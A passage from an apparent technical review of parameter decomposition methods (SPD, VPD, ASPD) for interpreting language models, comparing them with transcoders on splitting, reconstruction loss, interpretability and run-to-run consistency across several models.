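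APD had found 100 components in the same output matrix, roughly one per input. If the network needs all 50 of SPD's pieces for a single input, that input has an active count of 51 under SPD and only 2 under APD, so the smaller dictionary again has the larger count. Bushnaq and colleagues had considered both decompositions plausible beforehand, but they now prefer SPD's because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly and better fits theoretical work on computation in superposition. The identity matrix is stronger evidence because they knew the right number of pieces before running the method.

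A count of 51 exaggerates how complicated the computation is if 50 of the pieces act as one. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a rule for grouping subcomponents into components. It looks for the grouping with the lowest description length,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of token positions at which the network needs any member of group $i$, and $r_i$ is the group's total rank. Picking one group out of $k$ takes $\log_2 k$ bits, and $\alpha$ sets the price of each rank-one piece inside the group.

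If the network always needs 50 pieces together, grouping them replaces 50 picks with one and leaves the rank term unchanged, so it shortens the description length for any $\alpha$. For the two axis-aligned pieces, whether grouping helps depends on $\alpha$. The network needs each of them on three of the four inputs, and needs both on two. Suppose they belong to a larger network with about 1,024 groups, so that each pick takes 10 bits. Over the four inputs, the description length is $60+6\alpha$ for the separate pieces and $40+8\alpha$ for the group, so grouping is better if $\alpha$ is below 10. The group has an active count of 1 on every input, and is the single component that Braun and colleagues described.

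Nothing in the network determines $\alpha$, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully. They rarely used the groups in their analysis, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. The rule also compares importances only at the same token position. An attention mechanism may need one subcomponent at the position that attends and another at the position it attends to. The rule could put those two in separate groups even if neither is useful alone.

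### Adding capacity to a language model's decomposition

Nobody knows in advance the right number of pieces for a trained language model, but researchers can test whether the number they find depends on how many they make available. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their 67-million-parameter model with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the 38,912 subcomponents of the main decomposition. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were alive.

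The active count and reconstruction quality also stayed about the same, so VPD did not need the extra capacity to maintain either. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. Almost all latents were alive at both sizes, so the number in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

Even the smallest VPD run had nearly three times as many subcomponents as it used, so no run had to merge pieces for lack of subcomponents. Training may still have missed a finer decomposition that would have satisfied the objective equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same pattern in every model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy models with known mechanisms. This makes a general failure of training less likely, though training could still fail in this way on a language model.

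Elsewhere in the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report 9,972 live subcomponents for the main decomposition, using a different cutoff, a mean causal importance above $10^{-6}$. The stated cutoffs alone don't explain why this count is larger than the capacity test's. Importance never exceeds 1, so a subcomponent whose mean is above one in a million must have an importance above zero more than once per million tokens on average, and it would also pass the capacity test's cutoff if any value above zero counted as active. The capacity test presumably excluded very small importances or covered fewer matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues generally prefer the cutoff on the mean because subcomponents often have tiny, meaningless importances, while there is usually a sharp gap between the means of used and unused subcomponents. These choices affect the total, but the test for splitting depends only on whether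 the total rises with capacity.

The individual parts could still change even if the total stays steady. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared each live part of a small dictionary with the parts of a dictionary eight times as large, counting two parts as a match if their write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of the latents had more than one match, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

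The transcoder result is good evidence of splitting, but the VPD result is weaker evidence against it, because VPD's pieces vary so much between runs that many may have no match. Even at the same capacity, the best matches between VPD write vectors from different runs had an average similarity of only 0.48, below the cutoff, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders with the usual training objective. Bushnaq and colleagues report similar results for cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7, which partly answers this objection.

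In the one reported case where SPD split a broad mechanism, the cause was a higher importance penalty, not added capacity. In the toy network with 100 inputs, Bushnaq and colleagues found that too high a penalty split the rank-50 output matrix into about one subcomponent per input, many of which were also slightly important for other inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this splitting to a mistake in how SPD calculated importances, which they called a "math bug" in the post announcing VPD. SPD limits each predicted importance to the range from 0 to 1, but lets it fall slightly below zero to keep training from stalling. A negative importance allows a negative mask, which reverses a piece's contribution instead of removing it. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the splitting largely disappears once the masks cannot go below zero.

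Correcting the mistake does not remove the tradeoff. In the two-dimensional example, the importance penalty is $1.5\beta$ for the axis-aligned pieces and $\beta$ for the split ones, but the split ones also have an expected error of $\tfrac16$ under random masks. If we compare only these two decompositions and ignore other loss terms, splitting gives a lower loss when $\beta > \tfrac13$. If the worst masks count as much as the random ones, as in VPD, the average error from splitting rises to $\tfrac{7}{12}$, and splitting the broad pieces gives a lower loss only when $\beta > \tfrac76$.

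### Unrelated mechanisms in one piece

The importance penalty can also leave pieces too broad. In ping-pong superposition, it allows 64 separate circuits to be merged into eight rank-one pieces. The small dictionary is no advantage here, because each piece is active in eight kinds of situation that have nothing in common.

VPD's frequency penalty is meant to separate such circuits. If all importances are 0 or 1, the penalty is

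$$\frac1N\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c),$$

where $N$ is the number of token positions in the batch and $s_c$ is the number at which the network needs piece $c$. For importances in between, $s_c$ is the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over the positions. The logarithm makes the penalty more than double when $s_c$ doubles.

Suppose a batch has 1,024 positions and the network needs a certain piece at 512 of them. The piece contributes

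$$\frac{512\times\log_2 513}{1024}\approx4.50 .$$

If the piece combines two unrelated circuits that the network needs at 256 positions each, with no overlap, separating them lowers the total to about 4.00. The importance penalty, before its coefficient, is 0.5 in both cases, so the reduction comes from the frequency penalty. The reduction is larger for the 64 circuits. If exactly one is active at each position and all are equally common, the penalty is 7.01 for the eight merged pieces and 4.09 for the 64 separate ones.

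Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by the precision needed to write down a piece. Rounding a piece's numbers causes a small error wherever the network needs that piece. The more often the network needs it, the larger the total error, so keeping the total within a fixed limit takes finer rounding. The number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of the frequency. But they chose the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best one.

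The penalty does not break up a piece just because the network uses it often. Splitting the piece above into two halves that are both needed at all 512 positions would raise the penalty from 4.50 to 9.00. VPD found some very broad pieces in the language model. In the second attention layer, two subcomponents together make the model attend to recent tokens across several attention heads, the units that work in parallel within the layer. One is causally important on 96.7% of tokens and the other on 99.8%. Removing the first greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix changed the average attention very little.

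A commenter on the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that the method depends on each piece affecting only a few tokens, whereas the circuits most worth understanding are probably useful on many. The attention pair shows that VPD can find a mechanism that the model uses almost everywhere, but separating several such mechanisms is harder. If the network needs two circuits in the same matrix at exactly the same positions, neither penalty favors keeping them in separate pieces.

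Most pairs of circuits will fall between these extremes, coinciding at some positions but not others. VPD gives the frequency penalty half the weight of the importance penalty. With that weighting, two equally common circuits that together cover 512 of the 1,024 positions have a lower combined penalty as separate pieces if they coincide at fewer than about 44 positions. If the frequency penalty had a tenth of the importance penalty's weight, the limit would fall to about 26. Without a frequency penalty, any overlap would favour merging.

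### Whether the breadth is in the model

Some of the breadth that causal importance finds does come from the model's weights. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a hypothetical language model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some of the model's circuits read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the "size" direction, perhaps to work out something about a house or an economy.

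We can write the model's activation as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes, but adding both sums would count everything twice. Whichever we choose, some circuits will look needlessly complicated: a circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections in the animal description, and a circuit that reads "elephant" has fifty in the attribute description. A dictionary that contains all 1,050 directions at half strength does not help, because every circuit would then get half of its input through the wrong set. Bushnaq suggests decomposing the weights first and inferring the features from the directions that the circuits read.

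A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only combinations of them, since this model cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq answered that certain combinations are special because particular circuits read them, and that describing the model only in terms of attributes would hide those circuits.

Causal importance should keep the circuit that reads size as a single mechanism. Dividing it by animal would require a thousand directions in 50 dimensions. If these directions are evenly spread, the matrices $d_id_i^\top$ add up to 20 times the identity, compared with twice the identity in the two-dimensional example. The residual would have to cancel nearly all of this sum, and masks that removed the residual would cause very large errors. The overlap between the directions is a property of the model, and it limits how finely any decomposition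 can divide such a circuit.

The weights do not always settle the matter. Braun and colleagues expect parameter decomposition to find a mechanism for cats and another for cars, but not one for "cat or car" unless the network has machinery dedicated to that combination. Suppose that it does, in the form of a piece that reads the sum of the two directions and writes $u$. This piece is also the sum of two narrower ones:

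$$u\,(v_{\text{cat}}+v_{\text{car}})^\top=u\,v_{\text{cat}}^\top+u\,v_{\text{car}}^\top .$$

If the directions are at right angles and cats and cars never appear together, both descriptions pass every mask and have the same importance penalty. The frequency penalty then favours two pieces. The matrix is identical whether the network represents "cat or car" as a single idea or happens to write the same thing for two unrelated reasons, so the penalty favours two pieces in either case. This also applies to combinations that people would find natural. A piece that detects mammals by adding up the directions for cats, dogs and horses could split into three, although one broad mechanism would be the better description.

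The number of pieces in the language model must therefore depend partly on the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues confirm this in their training advice, warning that too low a weight on the frequency penalty tends to produce fewer pieces, each with several unrelated meanings. Their capacity test changed only the number of available subcomponents, and the total stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is evidence that the number of pieces VPD finds does not grow with the size of the dictionary, but a different frequency penalty could have produced a different, equally steady total. Choosing between such totals would require a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe finding one as an open problem.

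## A comparison on a small language model

A decomposition into a few broad pieces is only useful if those pieces reproduce what the network does. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on this, using the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model they had decomposed. They replaced all four MLP layers at once with sparse reconstructions and measured how much the model's cross-entropy loss rose. The VPD reconstruction keeps the subcomponents that the predictor marks as needed and removes the others. The transcoders, both per-layer and cross-layer, had dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 latents and used BatchTopK with an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active latents.

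The better method is the one that raises the loss less for the same number of active parts. But a transcoder latent and a VPD subcomponent are different objects, so the result could depend on how we count them.

### What one active part contains

A latent in a per-layer transcoder covers the whole route from a layer's input to its output. It reads a vector of 768 entries and writes another of 768, so it has 1,536 weights, ignoring its bias. A VPD subcomponent covers only half of this route, because it belongs to one of the layer's two matrices. In the first matrix, it reads 768 entries and writes to 3,072 neurons. In the second, it reads from the 3,072 neurons and writes 768 entries. Either way, it has

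$$768+3{,}072=3{,}840$$

weights, 2.5 times as many as the latent.

A cross-layer latent also has write directions for later layers. If it reads at layer $\ell$ of the four, it has

$$768+768\,(5-\ell)$$

weights. This gives 3,840 for a latent in the first layer and 1,536 for one in the last, with an average of 2,688 if every layer has the same number of active latents.

Bushnaq and colleagues used three counts so that their conclusion would not depend on a single definition. The simplest is the average number of active parts per module, where a module is either one layer's set of latents or one weight matrix. The second is the number of active parts that contribute to one MLP layer's output, which includes the subcomponents of both matrices and, for a cross-layer transcoder, latents from earlier layers. The third is the number of weights in all the active parts. The table applies the three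 counts to an invented case in which every module has 16 active parts.

| | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per module | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Active parts per MLP output | 16 | 40 | 32 |
| Weights in one active part | 1,536 | 2,688 | 3,840 |
| Weights in all active parts, four layers | 98,304 | 172,032 | 491,520 |

The cross-layer figure of 40 is an average over four layers, with 16 latents contributing to the first layer's output, 32 to the second, 48 to the third and 64 to the fourth.

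With the same number of active parts per module, VPD uses five times as many weights as a per-layer transcoder, so counting weights is the hardest of the three tests for VPD. But none of the counts includes the layer's original neurons, which VPD's subcomponents act through, whereas a transcoder has to build the layer's nonlinear behaviour out of its own latents. On the other hand, the counts also leave out dictionary size. Picking one latent out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, while picking one of the 3,072 or 3,584 subcomponents available in an MLP matrix takes less than 12.

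### Results with each method's usual training

VPD did better than both kinds of transcoder on all three counts. For a given level of sparsity, it raised the loss less, even when Bushnaq and colleagues measured sparsity by counting weights.

However, the test measured the quality of the model's final predictions, which VPD trains on and standard transcoders do not. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair to the transcoders.

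VPD also trained on about 13.1 billion tokens (400,000 steps, each with 64 sequences of 512 tokens), about 26 times as many as the transcoders' 500 million. All the transcoders used the same learning rate, whereas the team tuned VPD's settings throughout the project. Training the transcoders longer or tuning them more might have narrowed the gap.

Another difference is that VPD's predictor can use other layers and later text to choose the active parts, while a transcoder latent cannot. The later text includes the token that the model has to predict, so the choice of active parts could in principle carry hints about that token, which cannot happen with a transcoder. VPD's training does not obviously reward this, because the target is the original model's predictions rather than the actual text.

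VPD's developers ran the comparison themselves. According to the contributions statement by Bushnaq and colleagues, Bart Bussmann trained the transcoders and analysed the reconstruction results. Bussmann was also lead author of the paper that introduced BatchTopK, so a careless baseline is less likely. The team published its code and training logs, so other researchers can check the settings and repeat the runs.

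### Transcoders trained on the final predictions

Bushnaq and colleagues removed the difference in objective by training a second group of transcoders to minimise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, as VPD does. Once a transcoder replaces the first MLP layer, its errors change the inputs to later layers. In the error-propagating protocol, each transcoder reads these altered inputs. In the clean-input protocol, each transcoder reads the input its layer would receive in the original model. The single-layer protocol replaces only one MLP layer at a time, so no transcoder receives another's errors.

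If a transcoder reproduced its layer exactly, all three protocols would give the same result. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders under each protocol and tested them under the others. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy loss for the per-layer transcoders.

| Training protocol | Same protocol in the test | Different protocol in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
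| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with errors passed on |
| Single-layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four layers replaced |

VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. Its advantage disappears when the transcoders train on the same objective and the test matches their training. For example, clean-input transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

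The transcoders did much worse under a different protocol. An increase of 0.42 in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token from one in 15 to about one in 23, while an increase of 3 lowers it to about one in 300. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors. Suppose the first MLP layer should add 1.0 to some entry of the model's vector, but its transcoder adds only 0.8. A later transcoder trained on the altered input can learn to detect the shortfall and add the missing 0.2. The final prediction is then correct, although the original layer that this transcoder replaces makes no such correction. If the later transcoder receives the clean input instead, the entry is 1.0 and the transcoder adds nothing, so the shortfall remains in the output.

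The transcoders trained one layer at a time could not learn such corrections. They were the most robust of the three groups, but their errors still accumulated when Bushnaq and colleagues inserted all four together.

### How much the sparsity criterion explains

Transcoders trained on the final predictions match or beat VPD under their own protocol, even though they still count a latent as active when it fires. Much of VPD's lead in the first comparison therefore came from what each method was trained to reproduce. That makes the first comparison weak evidence that counting needed pieces gives a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy than counting firing latents.

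VPD's stability across protocols is harder to explain by the objective, because the transcoders had the same objective and lacked that stability. Bushnaq and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that each VPD training step masks pieces in a random selection of the model's 24 weight matrices and leaves the others whole, so VPD trains under conditions that resemble all three protocols. The second is that VPD's pieces come from the original weights and act through the original neurons, so the reconstruction is part of the layer's own computation instead of a new function that imitates it.

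The first explanation does not require causal importance. A transcoder trained while replacing a random selection of layers and switching between clean and altered inputs could not rely on a fixed pattern of errors, so it might also become more stable. The comparison does not include such a transcoder, so we cannot yet tell how much of VPD's stability comes from its sparsity criterion and how much from the variety of its training conditions.

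VPD has higher loss than the transcoders in the matched tests. Bushnaq and colleagues say this is expected of a faithful method, because a method that can compensate for errors will beat one that cannot. The transcoders fail under other protocols, which supports the claim that they compensate for errors. Those failures don't establish that VPD is faithful, and VPD's predictions also collapse when an adversary searches long enough for harmful masks.

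VPD's stable performance is less impressive when only one layer is replaced. Replacing one layer should be much easier than replacing four, and the transcoders trained for this task had an increase of only 0.13 to 0.19. VPD's increase was at least 0.32, about twice as much. Stable performance is valuable to a researcher who wants one decomposition for many purposes, but a researcher studying a single MLP layer would lose less accuracy with a transcoder trained for that layer.

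### Masking the whole model

VPD can also reduce the attention layers to their needed subcomponents, which none of these transcoders do. Across all 24 matrices, an average of 205 subcomponents are needed per token position, with 44.6 in the first layer, 18.9 in the second, 49.5 in the third and 92.0 in the fourth. Even if all 205 were in the eight MLP matrices, the average would be about 26 per matrix, so VPD's count is well within the range that the transcoders covered.

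Bushnaq and colleagues mask the whole model in different ways, leaving out the Delta components. They convert each masked model's loss into the share of pretraining compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Cross-entropy loss | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
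| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random masks do less damage than keeping only the needed pieces because they leave, on average, half of each piece whose importance is zero. The last column falls steeply because models improve quickly early in training and slowly later, so a difference of 0.01 in loss near the end corresponds to almost a fifth of the compute.

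The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues could find was for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents in a single layer of GPT-4, which recovered 10%. They consider VPD's result favourable because it covers a whole model. But the measure depends on how long each model trained. If a model trained well past the point where its loss levels off, even a small increase will return the loss to its level early in training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the comparison assumes the two models are similar in this respect, which may not be true.

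These figures are also difficult to reconcile with the tests on MLP layers. Keeping only the needed pieces in all 24 matrices raised the loss by 0.23, from 2.71 to 2.94, but the increase was at least 0.32 when VPD replaced only MLP layers. Masking fewer matrices should normally raise the loss less, so the two evaluations probably differed in some other way, such as the text they used. A difference of about 0.1 is small compared with the transcoders' worst results, but large enough to affect the close comparisons in the matched tests.

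### Finding the intruder

Parts can be hard to understand even when few are active and the loss is low. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how understandable the parts were using intruder detection. They gave a language model several passages that activated a latent or subcomponent and one "intruder" that did not, then asked it to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The intruder should be easy to find if the part responds to one recognisable kind of text, such as closing brackets in code.

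The test used the latents' activations for transcoders and causal importance for VPD, so a passage counted as an example for VPD only if the model supposedly needed the piece there. Bushnaq and colleagues chose intruders with a similar density of activations, which keeps the judge from identifying the intruder just by how often the latent or piece is active in the passage.

VPD's score was much lower when every importance above zero counted than when only those above 0.1 did. Suppose a piece has an importance of 0.9 on closing brackets and 0.02 on various unrelated words. If the examples include both, the judge may see no common theme, although the piece has a clear main role.

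With the cutoff of 0.1, VPD's score was competitive with those of transcoders trained on layer outputs and higher than those of transcoders trained on final predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the cutoff by showing that removing the pieces below it raises the loss only slightly, from 2.94 to 2.95. This is a good reason to think that the discarded importances contribute little to the model's predictions.

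The cutoff still makes the comparison less even, because the transcoders might also have scored higher without their weakest activations, although BatchTopK already removes many of these. The figure of 205 active subcomponents per position also includes the small importances that make the subcomponents look incoherent, whereas the better intruder score excludes them.

Training on final predictions improved the transcoders' reconstruction but made their latents less coherent. VPD also trains on final predictions but avoids much of this drop in coherence, which is better evidence for its approach than the first reconstruction result. A local training signal may also help VPD, though. In a separate comparison on larger models, Cao and colleagues found that adding a loss on each matrix's own output made VPD's pieces easier to interpret.

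### Agreement between training runs

If a method finds parts that belong to the network, we might expect it to find roughly the same parts when training starts from different random values. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method five times and measured the average cosine similarity between closest matches. According to Goodfire's published run list, the transcoders in this test had about 4,000 latents, with an average of 16 active.

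| Parts compared | Training objective | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer latents | Layer outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer latents | Layer outputs | 0.61 |
| Per-layer latents | Final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer latents | Final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD write vectors | Final predictions | 0.48 |
| VPD read vectors | Final predictions | 0.52 |

VPD's vectors scored about 0.13 before training. Even random vectors score above zero in this test, because the best match among thousands of candidates will point in a somewhat similar direction by chance.

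The similarity is lower, at 0.28, for whole subcomponents. This follows largely from the arithmetic of rank-one matrices. The cosine similarity of $u_1v_1^\top$ and $u_2v_2^\top$ is the product of the similarities of their vectors:

$$\cos(u_1,u_2)\times\cos(v_1,v_2).$$

The similarity of two subcomponents as matrices is the product of their write-vector and read-vector similarities, so similarities of 0.48 and 0.52 give only 0.25. The score of 0.28 is therefore not comparable with the transcoders' 0.81, which is not such a product. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised the score only to 0.32, so most of the variation between runs does not come from dividing the same components differently.

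Standard transcoders are clearly more consistent than VPD, but their consistency falls by almost half, to slightly below VPD's, when they are trained on final predictions. The causal criterion is therefore unlikely to be the main reason VPD's pieces vary. A standard transcoder has to match a layer's output, which is 768 numbers at every position. Training on final predictions leaves it more freedom, because many different internal changes can produce nearly the same predictions.

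Adding the layer outputs to VPD's objective might make its pieces more consistent. Bushnaq and colleagues normally leave them out, because a decomposition that matched every internal activation would also have to reproduce interference that has no effect on the model's predictions. In one run, they added a term for internal activations, which reduced the error on them from 0.41 to 0.33. VPD therefore reproduces these activations almost as well without the term as with it.

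Consistency between runs is also limited evidence that a method has found the right parts, because the method could make the same mistake every time. Bushnaq and colleagues regard faithfulness to the network as more important. The score of 0.81 may not hold for larger dictionaries, since most latents in Shabalin and Piotrowski's widest transcoders had no close match in a second run.

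## Tests on larger models and criteria that combine the two

Researchers used VPD to decompose a language model with 67 million parameters, but they use transcoders on models with billions. To apply parameter decomposition to larger models, they have mostly limited it to a few sentences or a single weight matrix.

### Two facts in GPT-2 small

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to the 12-layer GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf.

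These few sentences leave most of the model's weights unused, so training can build a shortcut in those weights and mark the real mechanism as unneeded. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" directly. To prevent this, Christensen and Smith masked a random subset of layers at each step and left the others unmasked. A shortcut then fails at any step where its layer keeps the original weights. VPD later used a similar random selection of matrices.

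SPD found 96 active subcomponents in total. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport, but had little effect on unrelated facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed only the link from athlete to sport.

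This suppression differs from setting a mask to zero. For a subcomponent with unit-length directions $\hat u$ and $\hat v$, the edit is

$$W\leftarrow W-(\hat u^\top W\hat v)\,\hat u\hat v^\top ,$$

which removes everything that the matrix sends from $\hat v$ to $\hat u$, including what other subcomponents contribute. The result is good evidence that these directions carry the two facts, but weaker evidence that SPD divided the matrix correctly.

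Christensen and Smith also decomposed a two-layer attention model that finds an earlier copy of a marker token and repeats the token after it. Five of its six matrices needed one subcomponent each. The sixth, which carries the repeated token's identity, needed 11, about five of them at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because one rank-one piece cannot distinguish 128 possible tokens. As with the rank-50 output matrix in the earlier toy network, the higher count reflects the rank of one step rather than the number of steps.

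SPD lacked the adversarial masks and frequency penalty that VPD added later, and Bushnaq and colleagues consider these additions crucial. The GPT-2 result is therefore weak evidence of how VPD would perform on a larger model and ordinary text.

### One sparse code for activations and weights

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues compared VPD with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), on models with up to 8 billion parameters. ASPD uses one sparse code both to describe the activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, and to determine which pieces of a weight matrix are on.

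An encoder reads the vector $r$ that the model carries between layers and produces a code $s$ with one entry for each weight piece. BatchTopK makes the code sparse. Leaving out biases, ASPD then computes

$$\hat r=\sum_c s_c\,d_c,\qquad \hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c,$$

where $x$ is the matrix's input, and the gate $g_c$ is 1 if $s_c>0$ and 0 otherwise. The first sum uses the code to rebuild $r$, and the second uses the gated pieces to rebuild the matrix's output $y=Wx$. The loss is

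$$\|y-\hat y\|_2^2+\lambda_{\text{act}}\|r-\hat r\|_2^2+\lambda_{\text{sparse}}L_{\text{sparse}}(s).$$

In practice, Cao and colleagues divide both errors by the variance of the vector being rebuilt and set $\lambda_{\text{act}}=1$. BatchTopK already fixes the active count, so they leave out the last term.

In ASPD, a piece can respond to one property of the text while reading a different direction. For example, if an entry of the code is 3 and the matching piece has a read-out of −2, the entry adds $3d_c$ to the rebuilt activation and the piece writes $-2u_c$. In the PD Transcoder, a transcoder that Cao and colleagues recast as a parameter decomposition, one number is both gate and read-out, so a piece with a read-out of −2 would be off.

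Ideally, Cao and colleagues would remove each piece, record how much every activation feature changed, and penalise the total so that each piece affected only a few features. With 36,864 pieces and as many features, that would take about 1.36 billion measurements per training step. The shared code is a substitute that needs less computation. It assigns one feature to each piece in advance, without a test of whether removing the piece changes that feature.

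ASPD therefore decomposes the weights into pieces but counts only the pieces that fire. A piece fires when its entry in the code is above zero, even if its read-out is zero.

### Scores on three models

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: the first MLP matrix of layer 0 in GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix of layer 13 in Gemma-2-2B, and the attention output matrix of layer 17 in Qwen-3-8B. They used 24,576 pieces for GPT-2 and 36,864 for each of the other two, trained every method on 2 billion tokens, and aimed for an average of 32 active pieces.

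The first test was intruder detection, where guessing would score 0.20. The table includes scores for VPD with an added loss on the matrix's own output, and for VPD when only importances above 0.1 count as active.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
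| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with local loss, importance above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The margins of error are between 0.02 and 0.04. On the two larger models, the judge did about as well as guessing with pieces from plain VPD but could usually recognise those from ASPD. VPD's pieces also overlapped more. On Gemma, two VPD pieces shared on average 44% of the kinds of token on which either was active, compared with 3% for ASPD.

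The cutoff makes a large difference on GPT-2, where it brings VPD level with the PD Transcoder. Cao and colleagues describe VPD's filtered scores on the two larger models as near chance, but with the local loss, those scores reach 0.38 on Gemma, above the PD Transcoder's 0.29, and 0.34 on the other model. ASPD still scores well above VPD on both.

The PD Transcoder's low score on Gemma is hard to explain. Cao and colleagues suggest that many pieces end up almost unused because its gate depends on activations from inside the MLP layer, which contain less information than the vector carried between layers. But on Qwen its gate also depends on activations from inside a layer, and it scored 0.60. ASPD's gate has more information there because it uses the vector after the attention layer has added its output, so it can use the result of the matrix's computation to choose the pieces.

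### Editing one feature at a time

In a second test, Cao and colleagues tried to change one feature by deleting a few weight pieces. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and chose a target feature. They then estimated which pieces affected it most, subtracted between 1 and 50 of them from the original matrix, and ran the model on a million tokens. Localisation is the share of the total change in feature activations that falls on the target. The ratio is localisation divided by its value when the same number of random pieces are deleted.

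| Method | Ratio, GPT-2 small | Ratio, Gemma-2-2B | Ratio, Qwen-3-8B | Localisation, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 5.3% |
| PD Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 5.0% |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0% |
| VPD with local loss | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.1% |

Choosing VPD pieces by their estimated effect worked no better than choosing at random. When Cao and colleagues edited up to 50 target features together in Qwen, ASPD's ratio rose to 11.1, compared with 2.0 for the PD Transcoder and 0.8 for VPD.

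The ratios exaggerate the difference between ASPD and the PD Transcoder. On Qwen, about 5% of the change fell on the target with either method. ASPD has the higher ratio because deleting random pieces put only roughly 0.8% of the change on the target, compared with 2% for the PD Transcoder. Even with the best edits, about 95% of the change fell on other features.

The test also measures changes in the matrix's output, not in the model's predictions. VPD trains each piece not to affect the predictions when that piece is unneeded, but an unneeded piece can still change the matrix's output a great deal. Conversely, an ASPD edit could cleanly alter one feature without affecting the model's predictions.

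In a third test, Cao and colleagues paired each piece with the autoencoder feature it affected most. A language model judged, on a scale from 1 to 3, whether the two were active on similar text, and the score was the average rating minus the average for random pairs. On Qwen, ASPD scored 0.61, the PD Transcoder 0.64 and VPD 0.17.

Both the editing and matching tests depend on a sparse autoencoder, which is built on activation sparsity. Cao and colleagues trained it separately, so ASPD was not just matching its own code. But the autoencoder uses BatchTopK with an active count of 32, the same settings as ASPD and the PD Transcoder. This may favour methods that divide activations in the same way. The intruder test does not use the autoencoder, and VPD also did badly on it.

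Cao and colleagues also trained ASPD on all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In an attention head that detects repeated sequences, they found one piece for names and another for tokens that follow names. Removing both suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. They found no piece specific to "Mary" or to the token after "John", and suggest that a larger dictionary might contain one. How broad a piece is in ASPD may therefore depend on how many pieces are available, as it does in a transcoder.

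### The causal criterion and the distant signal

VPD differs from ASPD in what it counts and in where its training signal comes from. VPD measures how removals affect the model's final predictions, while ASPD compares its reconstruction with the output of the matrix it is decomposing. Cao and colleagues attribute much of VPD's difficulty to its signal having to pass back through all the later layers to reach a matrix in the middle of a deep model.

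Distance from the output does not explain the scores on its own. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2's layer 0, which has 11 layers after it, but only 0.20 on Gemma's layer 13, which has 12. Layer 0 may be easier because it works on vectors that still closely reflect individual tokens. It is also unusually important to GPT-2. Christensen and Smith found that the model could no longer answer a prompt when they zeroed its first MLP layer, but could still answer it when they zeroed a middle one.

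A matrix that matters less to the predictions gives VPD less to learn from. If the rest of an 8-billion-parameter model can largely compensate for changes to one attention matrix, removing pieces of that matrix will barely affect the output, whether or not the pieces form a sensible decomposition. The importance penalty then determines much of the result. This would be a weakness of the causal criterion itself when researchers decompose only one matrix. Decomposing the whole model might reduce the problem, because the other matrices would also lose their unneeded pieces.

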